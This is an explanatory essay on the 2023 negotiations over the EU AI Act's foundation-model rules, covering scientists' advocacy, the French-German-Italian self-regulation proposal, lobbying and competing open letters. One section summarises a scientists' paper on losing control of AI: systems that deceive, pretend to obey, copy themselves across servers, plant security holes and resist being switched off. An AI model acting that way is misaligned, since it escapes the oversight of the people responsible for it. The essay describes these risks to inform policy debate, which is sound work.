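# AI scientists and the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models

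## Foundation models, the AI Act and the scientists involved

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and part of it governs the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. While the EU institutions were negotiating that part in 2023, several of the field's best-known researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, were warning that people could lose control of future AI systems. They wanted governments to impose binding rules on the companies that build them. Whether their advocacy shaped the law and whether the law addresses the danger they feared are separate questions, because legislators may have their own reasons for adopting the rules scientists want, and may also listen to scientists but write rules aimed mostly at other harms.

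### What a foundation model is

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), researchers at Stanford University explained that they chose the name because such a model is central to many products but "incomplete", and someone still has to adapt it to a particular job. The European Parliament (2024) gave a legal definition in amendments adopted in June 2023 and published in the EU's Official Journal the following January. Under this definition, a foundation model learns from a very large and varied body of data, aims at "generality of output", and can serve many different purposes once someone adapts it.

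Suppose a small firm wants to sell hospitals a tool that drafts discharge letters. It can't afford to train a capable language model from scratch, so it starts from another developer's model. It can send text to the model on the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, or it can obtain a copy and train it further on hospital letters. Either way, the firm adds its own instructions, interface and checks, and sells the result. Developers also build products on their own models. The Brussels news outlet Euractiv gave GPT-4 as its example of a foundation model and ChatGPT as the most famous application built on it.

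The Stanford researchers pointed out that every product inherits the defects of the model it is built on. The firm that sells the product often cannot see or repair those defects. The Parliament gave this as a reason for placing duties on the model's developer as well as the product's seller.

Both of these companies are providers under EU law. A provider develops a model or a system and places it on the EU market. A downstream provider, like the firm with the discharge letters, builds on another company's model. A "system" is the finished thing that people use, and a "model" is the component inside it. The final Act replaces the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model", which means roughly the same.

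### From rules on uses to rules on models

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law. The elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each settle a position on the draft. Negotiators from all three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council must both approve it. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months, and the country that holds this presidency negotiates for the others.

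The Commission's April 2021 draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, imposed heavy obligations on high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, and left most others unregulated. It did not mention foundation models, which are not built for a particular use and so did not clearly fit any of its categories.

National governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT was released. In May 2022 they discussed a French presidency text that defined general-purpose AI systems and included open-source software in the definition, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. (Eighteen months later, France argued for self-regulation, together with Germany and Italy.) The governments agreed on the Council's position on 18 November 2022, and OpenAI released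 ChatGPT before ministers formally adopted it on 6 December.

The Council had agreed on a cautious approach. According to its press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), certain requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems that other companies might integrate into high-risk ones. The Commission would first have to consult, assess the impact and write a separate implementing act specifying how they would apply. Whether the requirements applied would still depend on how a system was used.

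The Parliament went much further on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, on the count that the lawyers' network GALA (2023) reported. Its new Article 28b put duties on the provider of any foundation model before release, whatever the eventual use, and an open-source licence gave no exemption. The provider would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, for instance with the help of independent experts, and document the risks it could not remove;
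- use only datasets that it had examined for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity;
- work to reduce energy use and waste;
- write documentation that lets downstream providers meet their own duties, and keep it for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

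Providers of models that generate text, images, audio or video also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used for training, among other duties. The law blog Inside Privacy described the foundation-model rules as perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

The list includes "corrigibility", a term from AI safety research that means a system lets people correct it or switch it off. The Parliament thus included something close to the scientists' worry in its text, but only as one of six items and without indicating how a company should measure it. The same amendments defined "large training runs" as the production of powerful models with computing resources "above a very high threshold", but gave no figure for that threshold.

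Spain took over the presidency in July 2023 and looked for a compromise. On 17 October it sent the other governments a paper with possible concessions for the trilogue a week later, according to Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023). *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement from the European AI Forum, described the plan's three tiers as transparency requirements for all foundation models, additional requirements for "very capable" ones, and a tier for general-purpose AI systems. Later accounts describe two tiers, with light duties for all models and stricter ones for the most capable. Stanford CRFM (2023), the centre behind the 2021 report, described the Spanish position that way by 1 December.

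After the trilogue of 24 October, a deal along these lines seemed close. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted that the Parliament had given up its uniform rules for all foundation models, and that the stricter duties would fall mainly on the leading providers, most of them outside Europe. Spain produced a draft on 5 November. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the plan for supervision that Spain added two days later. Only the Commission would investigate and enforce certain duties, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and it could demand access to a model to do so. For "high-impact" models it would have to use adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. By mid-November, France, Germany and other governments were opposing the tiers, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators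 attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

### Bengio, Hinton and Russell

Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and was scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, in 2023. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, and signed the foreword to its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). He was also one of the chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice for GPAI models.

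Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, shared the Turing Award with Bengio and later won a Nobel Prize in physics. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI.

Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) calls the AI textbook he co-wrote the world's standard one. For years before ChatGPT was released, he had been working on how to keep AI systems under human control.

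All three had already signed public warnings. In March 2023 Bengio and Russell signed an open letter calling for laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May all three signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Russell told TIME that the situation had changed by October because governments now accepted that the risks were real and were asking what to do about them.

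### The paper of 24 October 2023

Their answer, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), appeared on the day of the trilogue, though its timing had more to do with the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted a week later. It sets out the risks of advanced AI and a list of measures in a few pages. Russell was among the 24 authors, as were the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Several news reports called this paper an open letter, including Mukherjee (2023), *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries*. TIME did too at first, then printed a correction.

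The argument about control begins with the race between companies to build AI systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work. Technology companies had the cash to scale up the largest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and the authors took seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical domains within that decade or the next. Companies were also making their systems autonomous, so that they could plan, act in the world and pursue goals. Developers had already given GPT-4 tools for browsing the web and running chemistry experiments. A malicious user can give an autonomous system undesirable goals on purpose, and a well-meaning developer can do so by accident, because no one knows how to reliably align AI behaviour with complex values.

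The paper gave reasons to doubt that people would simply switch such a system off. Computer worms, though crude, have long managed to spread and avoid detection, and AI was getting better at hacking, deception and strategic planning. A capable system could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers around the world and plant security holes in the software it helps to write. People might also hand over control themselves, without any plotting by the system. Once AI works faster and more cheaply than human staff, a company or an army that insists on checking its decisions may lose out to one that does not. The paper concluded that "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems", with human extinction as the worst outcome.

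In October 2023, the argument concerned systems that nobody had built. The paper conceded that existing systems had limited autonomy and that some of the failures it described, such as a model pretending to obey, were known only from theory. It gave no probability for any step in the argument. Its more modest claim, which did not depend on a forecast, was that if someone developed an advanced autonomous system at the time, nobody would know how to make it safe or test whether it was. This is awkward for a legislature, which cannot very well require a test that does not exist. The Parliament had faced the same difficulty in June, when it admitted that methods for outside auditing of foundation models were still being developed.

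The paper called for national institutions with technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly, which could also support international agreements. It also proposed that governments adopt measures that become stricter as AI systems become more capable. Bengio and colleagues sharpened several of these measures in a revised version.

| Systems | Measures in the paper of 24 October 2023 | Changes in the revised version |
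|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI in general | Registration of models; protection for whistleblowers; incident reporting; monitoring of model development and supercomputer use; access for regulators before deployment, to test for dangerous capabilities | Registration covers frontier systems still in development |
| Systems with hazardous capabilities | National and international safety standards that depend on capabilities; legal accountability of developers and owners for harms they could have foreseen and prevented | Companies have to show that their plans keep risks below an acceptable level |
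| Exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control | Readiness to license development, to pause it in response to worrying capabilities, to mandate access controls and to require security that withstands state-level hackers | Governments should be ready to halt deployment as well as development, and to restrict the systems' autonomy in key roles in society |

The change to registration matters more than it looks if the danger comes from what a model can do, because a regulator who first hears of the model after training has lost the chance to intervene early. The second change moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the company.

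The paper also recommended that large companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Until regulation was in place, it said, companies should promise specific safety measures that would take effect if specified dangerous capabilities turned up in their systems. When a version of the paper came out in *Science* in May 2024, Russell said that it "calls for strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

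Licensing drew the most immediate objection, as some developers and commentators warned that it would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was a "completely false argument", since only companies developing the largest and most capable models would need a licence. Russell pointed out that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do, yet tens of thousands of cafés and restaurants still open every year. Bengio's reply is convincing for small firms that build on somebody else's model, but less so for young companies that want to train their own frontier models, such as Europe's Mistral AI, which was complaining loudly about the burden of the AI Act.

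Some of these demands were already in the EU texts of 2023. Article 28b included registration and a role for independent experts, and the Spanish plan gave the Commission access to models for its investigations, whereas the scientists wanted regulators to have access before deployment. But Article 28b did not require a licence or give anyone the power to stop a model's development. The scientists were closer to Spain than to the Parliament on whom to regulate. They wanted scrutiny most urgently for the few models trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and no undue hurdles for small and predictable ones. But Spain had circulated its tiers a week before the paper appeared, and the paper does not mention the AI Act, so any influence the scientists had on the tiered design came from what they had said and signed earlier in the year.

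## The French, German and Italian proposal for self-regulation

The Spanish plan for tiers met open resistance within three weeks of the trilogue. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace the breakdown to 9 November 2023, when several governments, led by France, Germany and Italy, opposed any rules for foundation models at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party. The next day, negotiators from the institutions met to discuss those rules. The Parliament's team walked out, reportedly two hours early, because Spain no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate, as the news outlet Table.Media reported in *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said the following week that when he left the room, he would have put the chances of agreement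 at 10 per cent at best, according to the privacy association IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

On Saturday 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. It was a "non-paper", an informal document that governments use to propose a position without formally committing to it. The press had it by the next day.

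### What the three governments proposed

The governments wanted the Act to regulate AI systems and their uses. For the foundation models underneath, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". For example, Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4. The codes could build on principles the G7 countries worked out that autumn in their "Hiroshima process". The governments explicitly rejected a two-tier approach.

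The only compulsory part was the model card, a document that would give the information needed to understand how a foundation model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. Developers would have to provide one for each foundation model. The paper's examples of what to include, taken from what developers already published, were the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use and potential limitations, the results of studies on bias, and adversarial security tests (red-teaming). A European AI governance body "could" help to write guidelines and "could" check whether developers followed them.

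Suppose the firm with the discharge letters builds its hospital tool on a model whose card leaves out the security test results. The firm reports this to the governance body, which publishes the suspected violation. The matter is closed if the developer then corrects the card, but a developer that refuses faces only bad publicity and no fine, because the governments wanted no sanctions during an observation period of unspecified length. If developers repeatedly failed to correct such breaches, the EU could analyse what had gone wrong, carry out an impact assessment and then set up a system of sanctions. That would probably have required new legislation, and the AI Act itself took more than three years to go from the Commission's draft to entry into force.

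Only breaches of the transparency requirements could start this process. Under the paper's wording, a developer that truthfully reported in its model card that testers had got the model to help with a cyberattack would have met its obligations, and nobody could have delayed the release. The paper mentions security against "abuse", but not the possibility that people could lose control of a model. It also omits registration, access for regulators before deployment and licensing, all of which the scientists had asked for on 24 October.

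It was also unclear whom the codes would bind. The paper calls the card mandatory for every foundation model, but the Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) describes voluntary commitments, binding on the companies that sign up. In Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), Jascha Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement and called the idea "regulation-washing".

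Critics tended to call the plan an exemption. Bareis asked whether the EU would exempt the big technology companies from accountability, and Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, later complained with two partner organisations that general-purpose AI was "largely exempted" even from the final Act. The three governments, which did not use the word, presented their plan as a different way of regulating the models, with a public body and the prospect of sanctions. "Exemption" describes the legal duties fairly well, because most of the Parliament's Article 28b would have disappeared. But every developer of a foundation model, however small, would still have had to publish a model card.

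The Parliament reacted badly. "This is a declaration of war," one of its officials said in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Voss, from the centre-right, had been sceptical of stricter rules for ChatGPT earlier in the year, but he also rejected the proposal. He argued that even minimal self-regulation must cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, and that the Parliament was asking for exactly these.

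But the Parliament could not outvote France, Germany and Italy. A qualified majority in the Council requires governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, and the three represent nearly half, so with one more country they could have blocked the law. By 21 November Table.Media did not expect a majority in the Council for statutory rules on foundation models. Even before the non-paper appeared, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei had mentioned the possibility of leaving foundation models to a future AI council and later implementing acts, but said he did not want this.

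### The arguments for regulating uses only

Italy, France and Germany argued mainly that the risks come from how people apply AI systems, not from "the technology itself". The same language model can suggest recipes and rank job applicants, but only the ranking can keep someone from getting a job. Since the Act already imposed heavy duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment, further duties on the model would, in this view, burden the harmless uses too. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, compared foundation models to the programming language C in a statement that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November. He argued that governments respond to malware written in C by banning the malware and strengthening networks, not by regulating the language.

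Bitkom, the German digital industry association, added in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) that a model's provider cannot foresee everything other companies will build on it, and so cannot fully prevent the harm their products may do. This is a reasonable objection to making the provider answer for every product. It is a weaker objection when the harm comes from capabilities that all those products get from the model. It also does not address the scientists' fear of a system that copies itself or resists being switched off, because such a system could do harm that no user had asked for.

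The three governments also argued that lawmakers should wait. They opposed "un-tested norms" and wanted codes of conduct "in the meantime". Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the German economy ministry, said that nobody had yet defined the technological and legal terrain. Bitkom pointed to the EU's data protection law, which still caused legal uncertainty after five years, and asked for thoroughness before speed. The scientists had themselves conceded that nobody could yet test whether an advanced autonomous system was safe, but they concluded that governments should act early.

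Somebody also had to decide which models belonged in the upper tier. DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), a letter of 23 November from more than 30 representatives of the European digital industry, claimed that "very capable" and "high-impact" were concepts that "cannot be measured". Bitkom objected that the tiers would sort models by size, which does not measure risk. This was a fair complaint at the time. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the Council wanted the Commission to define the most powerful models within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself. Companies therefore could not yet be certain whether the proposed duties would apply to them.

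Finally, Mistral and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha feared that the rules would slow them down while they were trying to catch up with American companies that had far more money, data and computing power. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and by then a co-founding adviser of Mistral, wrote that the Parliament's provisions would in practice prohibit European large language models. The three governments did not ask for special treatment for small firms, however. According to Reuters, they worried that customers would trust European providers less if the rules bound only the large providers, most of which were American.

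The evidence for the burden was thin. DigitalEurope warned that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to comply with the Act, but that figure was for putting a single AI-enabled product on the market, not for training a foundation model. The discharge-letter firm would be a better example of who pays it than Mistral. The think tank The Future Society estimated that the stricter tier would have covered about ten providers, such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Binding rules also turned out to be acceptable to Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In the spring of 2024 Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder Jonas Andrulis called it fine after "significant improvements on the finish line", according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). The final text was milder than the Parliament's, so this doesn't prove that Article 28b would have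 been harmless to them.

### Who supported the proposal

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, also argued that the law should regulate uses rather than technologies. He told a start-up event in Paris on 17 November, the day before the non-paper, that regulation should be "controlled, not punitive", according to Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). After the institutions reached a deal in December, he still warned that Europe might end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023). Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, likewise said the law should regulate applications if Germany wanted to play "in the top AI league".

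Bitkom endorsed the three-country proposal by name. DigitalEurope's letter supported the governments' moves to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. The German AI Association (2023), which had more than 400 member companies, agreed that the Act should focus on applications and disliked tiers based on computing power. But many of its members build on other companies' models, and it warned that without proper documentation these members would face liability risks they could not manage. It therefore wanted a defined list of minimum duties for model developers. So Europe's smaller AI companies, one of the main groups the proposal was supposed to help, were divided over it.

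Lobbying may have influenced the proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year, 84 of them with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. The group later put industry's share for 2023 at 78 per cent. In the Parliament, industry accounted for 185 of 277 registered meetings on AI. Companies had also been making the argument for regulating uses for some time. Microsoft asked the Commission in March 2023 to focus on the risk of applications, and OpenAI had said much the same before it released ChatGPT.

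Unlike the American companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha had easy access to their own governments. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November, and Andrulis was a guest at the cabinet's retreat in August. In lobbying papers that the German watchdog LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the law should regulate applications and not models. Mistral was only a few months old and had 22 employees, but it met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after its founding. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) notes that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer.

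O's position was the most awkward. As a minister in 2022 he had said "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and America. After he left office, the French transparency authority barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. He still sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI, with Mensch, while campaigning against the Parliament's text.

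All of this shows that the companies had access to the governments, and that what the governments proposed closely matched what the companies asked for. It doesn't show that the governments would otherwise have accepted the tiers. Paris and Berlin had wanted national AI champions of their own accord, and an internal memo of April 2023 recommended that the German economy ministry make itself more visible in AI because of the media attention. The large American companies also wanted somewhat different things. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for the most advanced models, but Microsoft argued in October that the Act should cover only the most capable ones, which is close to the tiered approach the three governments opposed. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the talks thought Mistral had done the "dirty work" for both companies, which fits Google's position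 better than Microsoft's.

### Researchers against strict rules

Researchers had been divided since the spring. On 28 April 2023, before the Parliament voted, LAION, a German non-profit for open AI research, sent MEPs *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. Its supporters included ELLIS, a European network of AI laboratories; Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems; and Jürgen Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter, who invented the LSTM, a type of neural network. Irina Rish, a core member of Bengio's own institute, Mila, also signed.

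In a letter to the European Parliament, LAION argued that open-source models make AI safer because outsiders can inspect them and find their flaws. It also argued that if the law treated every foundation model as high-risk, only large companies with closed models could afford to comply, and Europe would depend on them. LAION asked the Parliament to make rules proportional to risk, exempt open-source models where appropriate from rules meant for closed services, and fund public supercomputers on which researchers could test the riskiest systems under supervision.

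Schölkopf told Hahn, in *Top researchers on the AI Act*, that the debate had become too heated. He thought terms such as "god-like AI" attracted a lot of media attention but did not help anyone understand what was at stake, and that scientists should try to calm the discussion. He also objected that uniform rules which hinder open-source work would make AI less transparent and less secure. Christoph Schuhmann, a co-founder of LAION, traced the category of general-purpose AI to Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. The category can't have come from the hearing in the Parliament where Tegmark spoke in March 2022, because the Slovenian presidency had already put an article on general-purpose AI into the Council's draft in 2021.

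The LAION letter's demand for proportional rules fits Spain's tiers at least as well as it fits a code without sanctions, although the letter is sometimes mistaken for an early version of the governments' position. Its signatories said that they "champion AI oversight", and they were objecting to an earlier draft that could have treated all general-purpose AI as high-risk.

Yann LeCun's opposition was closer to the companies'. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, was Meta's chief AI scientist. In June 2023 he was one of more than 150 executives, entrepreneurs and researchers who signed an open letter initiated by O, Airbus chairman René Obermann and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. They warned that the Parliament's text would expose developers of foundation models to disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and would open a "critical productivity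 gap" between Europe and the United States.

LeCun had an interest in the outcome, because his employer, Meta, was one of the few companies that built foundation models. He also signed almost five months before the non-paper existed, so his signature cannot count as support for the scheme it proposed. But The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame* was right that the dispute had set him against Bengio and Hinton, with whom he shared the Turing Award, since both were by then asking the EU to keep binding rules for these models.

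## The researchers' appeals of November 2023

Bengio, Hinton and many others made that request in open letters, newspaper articles and interviews in the second half of November 2023, shortly before the 6 December trilogue that was supposed to settle the Act. On 27 November, the negotiators ended another technical meeting without progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

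### The brief of April 2023

Most of their arguments predated the dispute. In October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published a letter in which ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, asked for duties on providers of general-purpose AI. They wanted providers and users to share responsibility "according to their level of control, resources and capabilities" (quoted in Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022).

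In April 2023 a group of researchers made a fuller case in a policy brief. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, led the work with Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute and colleagues from Mozilla, Yale and elsewhere. According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 institutions and individuals signed it.

They objected that the Commission's draft in effect exempted developers of general-purpose models from several of its requirements. They argued that much of the harm starts with a developer's choice of data and design, and that a company that builds a product on the model cannot effectively remove it later. They also thought the law should stop developers from handing over all responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. But they warned legislators against writing narrow tests into the law, because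 researchers were still arguing about how to evaluate these models and companies might turn a fixed test into a "superficial checkbox exercise".

The Parliament adopted Article 28b two months later. The timing doesn't prove that the brief influenced the article, but the researchers who appealed in November were defending rules that this earlier group had asked for.

### Who appealed to whom

In November, the Future of Life Institute published its own statement, *Protect the EU AI Act*, with no individual signatories. It called the exemption of foundation models "a dangerous misstep" and asked the EU to keep compulsory testing of models, by their developers and by outsiders, and the documentation that the Parliament wanted.

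In an interview with Table.Media on 24 November, Daniel Privitera said that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models, and that Europe would harm itself by letting American developers write their own rules. Privitera was a doctoral student at Oxford and the founder of KIRA, a German non-profit that works on the risks of AI. According to its entry in the German lobby register, KIRA campaigned for binding transparency and evaluation duties that would apply to providers and not only to users. It later urged the German government to approve the compromise reached in the trilogue.

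On 26 November AI4People, an institute for the ethics of AI, sent *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023) to Macron, the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni and the German chancellor Olaf Scholz. Journalists called it the Atomium letter, after the Brussels organisation that set up the institute. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, signed it with the institute's president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini. Most of the sixteen co-signatories were academics, many of them in law or ethics, such as Virginia Dignum of Umeå University and Mariarosaria Taddeo of Oxford. Another co-signatory was Patrice Chazerand, a former public affairs director of DigitalEurope, the association that had published the opposing industry letter three days before.

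In its letter, the AI4People Institute asked the three leaders to approve the Act "in its original form". The request was odd because the original draft of 2021 did not mention foundation models. The institute clarified its meaning the same day in a separate statement, *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), which defended the Parliament's proposal "entirely" and called self-regulation "NON-regulation". The institute also accused the three governments of representing "non-European interests". This accusation was at best half right, because Mistral and Aleph Alpha were European companies.

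The article in Le Monde, *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position historique de l'Europe* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023), appeared the next day, 27 November. It was written by a group of fourteen AI specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the Sorbonne who had also signed the AI4People letter, and Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society. The group addressed French readers, not a named official, and wanted the Act to keep binding rules for developers of foundation models, whatever their nationality.

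In a letter to the German government on 28 November, AI experts warned that people would regard the Act as a "historic failure" if it no longer covered foundation models, as Verfassungsblog quotes them. The next day, Euractiv reported on another letter, in which researchers, think tanks and civil society groups supported the Spanish plan. They also urged the EU to resist lobbying by large technology companies, according to *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023). One signatory was the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Its *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* describes the Spanish plan as a refinement of the Parliament's position.

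Hinton's role is less clear. The Innovator reported that he, Bengio and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed two open letters asking for a compromise, but it did not give their dates or addressees. These may be the letters of 28 and 29 November. In *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*, Marcus connects at least one of them with a website that explained the tiered approach, so that letter was part of the campaign for tiers.

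The German data protection authorities also called for regulation of foundation models, as Table.Media reported on 30 November. Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *European cultural communities call for human centric and culture-friendly AI regulation #AIACT* (2023), an appeal from an alliance of authors to Scholz and two of his ministers, collected more than 4,000 signatures. Bareis, in *Help against watering down the AI act!*, asked fellow internet researchers to sign a petition. Davies, in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, also reported a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, in which more than 80 per cent wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage. The campaign group Control AI was behind the poll, and the AI Act was not going to settle liability for damage.

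These people wanted different laws. The specialists in Le Monde and AI4People defended the Parliament's text, which covered every foundation model. Privitera, Marcus and the supporters of the Spanish plan wanted strict rules for only a few companies. According to one of the letters in The Innovator, there were fewer than 20 such companies in the world, each capitalised at more than 100 million dollars, compared with thousands of European companies that would use their models. Strict rules for a few companies were the more realistic demand, since the Parliament had already given up its uniform rules at the October trilogue. Both groups believed that the most powerful models should be subject to binding law. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM quoted Bengio as saying that exempting foundation models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public".

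### Why put duties on the developer

The specialists in Le Monde called foundation models notoriously unreliable and said that even their designers do not understand exactly how they work. This is an argument for regulation, but the governments could also take it as a reason to wait. Article 28b would have required appropriate levels of predictability and interpretability, and a company that does not understand its model may not know how to reach them.

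It is also hard to reconcile with the claim, in one of the letters The Innovator quotes, that only the providers of foundation models can "comprehensively address" the risks. If nobody understands the models, nobody can address their risks comprehensively. But the signatories' reasons do support a weaker claim, that developers are much better placed than their customers to discover a model's faults. Only the developer knows what data went into the model, how the safeguards work and where they are likely to fail. A developer can find out that its model invents facts without being able to explain why, just as a drug company can find out in a trial that a medicine damages the liver long before anyone knows the mechanism.

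The Le Monde specialists did not address the difficulty the April group had raised, that a legal duty to test is only as good as the tests. They also overstated the Parliament's text by writing that independent experts would have to test models before release and regularly afterwards. Article 28b mentioned independent experts as one way of identifying risks.

The next argument, which the Stanford researchers had also made in 2021, was that products inherit the defects of the model they are built on. The Future of Life Institute called the model a "single failure point" and gave the example of biased training data, which makes a model's outputs more discriminatory whatever the sellers of individual products do.

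The three governments would have answered that harm comes from how people use a model, as Mensch did when he compared foundation models to the programming language C. The institute addressed a similar comparison between models and hammers. It pointed out that opponents of gun control make the same argument, although restricting how a technology is made and distributed can reduce the damage even when it falls into the wrong hands. It also noted that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, so regulating a model as a product is not strange.

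Neither comparison settles much. A gun is made to do harm, while most uses of a language model are harmless, which is close to the governments' argument. A more useful distinction is between harms that depend on how a model is used, which rules on uses can address, and harms that come from the model itself and can appear in any product built on it. If a model readily produces instructions for writing malware, or false information, rules on uses leave every seller to find and fix the same fault separately. How many of the harms are of the second kind is an empirical question, and neither the institute nor the Le Monde group gave figures.

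The researchers also argued that companies selling applications could not patch flaws in the foundation model. According to one letter in The Innovator, severe risks "won't be mitigated at all" unless they are addressed there. This claim is too strong for everyday errors. The Future of Life Institute itself conceded that companies building applications can reduce factual mistakes. They can restrict the questions their product answers or have a person check the output. The claim is more plausible for dangerous knowledge, because a criminal who wants instructions for malware will avoid a product with good filters and use the model elsewhere.

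The Le Monde group thought this division of labour would hurt European industry. They wrote that Europe's success in aircraft, cars and energy depends on its mastery of safety-critical functions, and that its companies could bear sole responsibility for a supplier's unreliable component. Not everyone in those industries agreed; the chairman of Airbus had helped to start the June letter against the Parliament's text.

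DigitalEurope proposed instead that the Act promote information sharing and let companies allocate responsibilities among themselves. A large manufacturer might negotiate a decent agreement with a model developer, but a small firm usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, including the disclaimer. This was presumably why the European Digital SME Alliance, which the Future of Life Institute said spoke for 45,000 enterprises, wanted rules for foundation models, and why the German AI Association asked for minimum duties on the models' developers.

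### A hospital tool that invents a dose

Suppose the firm with the discharge letters sells its tool to a hospital. One patient's notes don't mention the dose of a blood thinner, so the model makes up a plausible one. A doctor signs the letter without noticing, and the patient takes too much. Suppose also that the tool counts as high-risk under the Act, which isn't certain for software that only drafts letters. The firm then has heavy duties under both proposals, but the proposals differ in what they require of the company that developed the model.

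| | Parliament's text (June 2023) | Joint non-paper (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer has to look for foreseeable risks to health, reduce them and reach an appropriate level of performance before release. The firm tests the finished tool. | The firm tests the finished tool. The developer reports results such as bias studies and security tests. |
| Documentation | The developer has to give the firm what it needs to meet its own duties, and keep the documents for ten years. The firm documents the tool. | The developer publishes a model card with the intended use and known limitations. The firm documents the tool. |
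| After the mistake | Authorities can ask whether the developer, the firm or both broke the law. | Authorities can pursue the firm. They can publish a breach by the developer if its card was incomplete, but cannot fine it during the observation period. |
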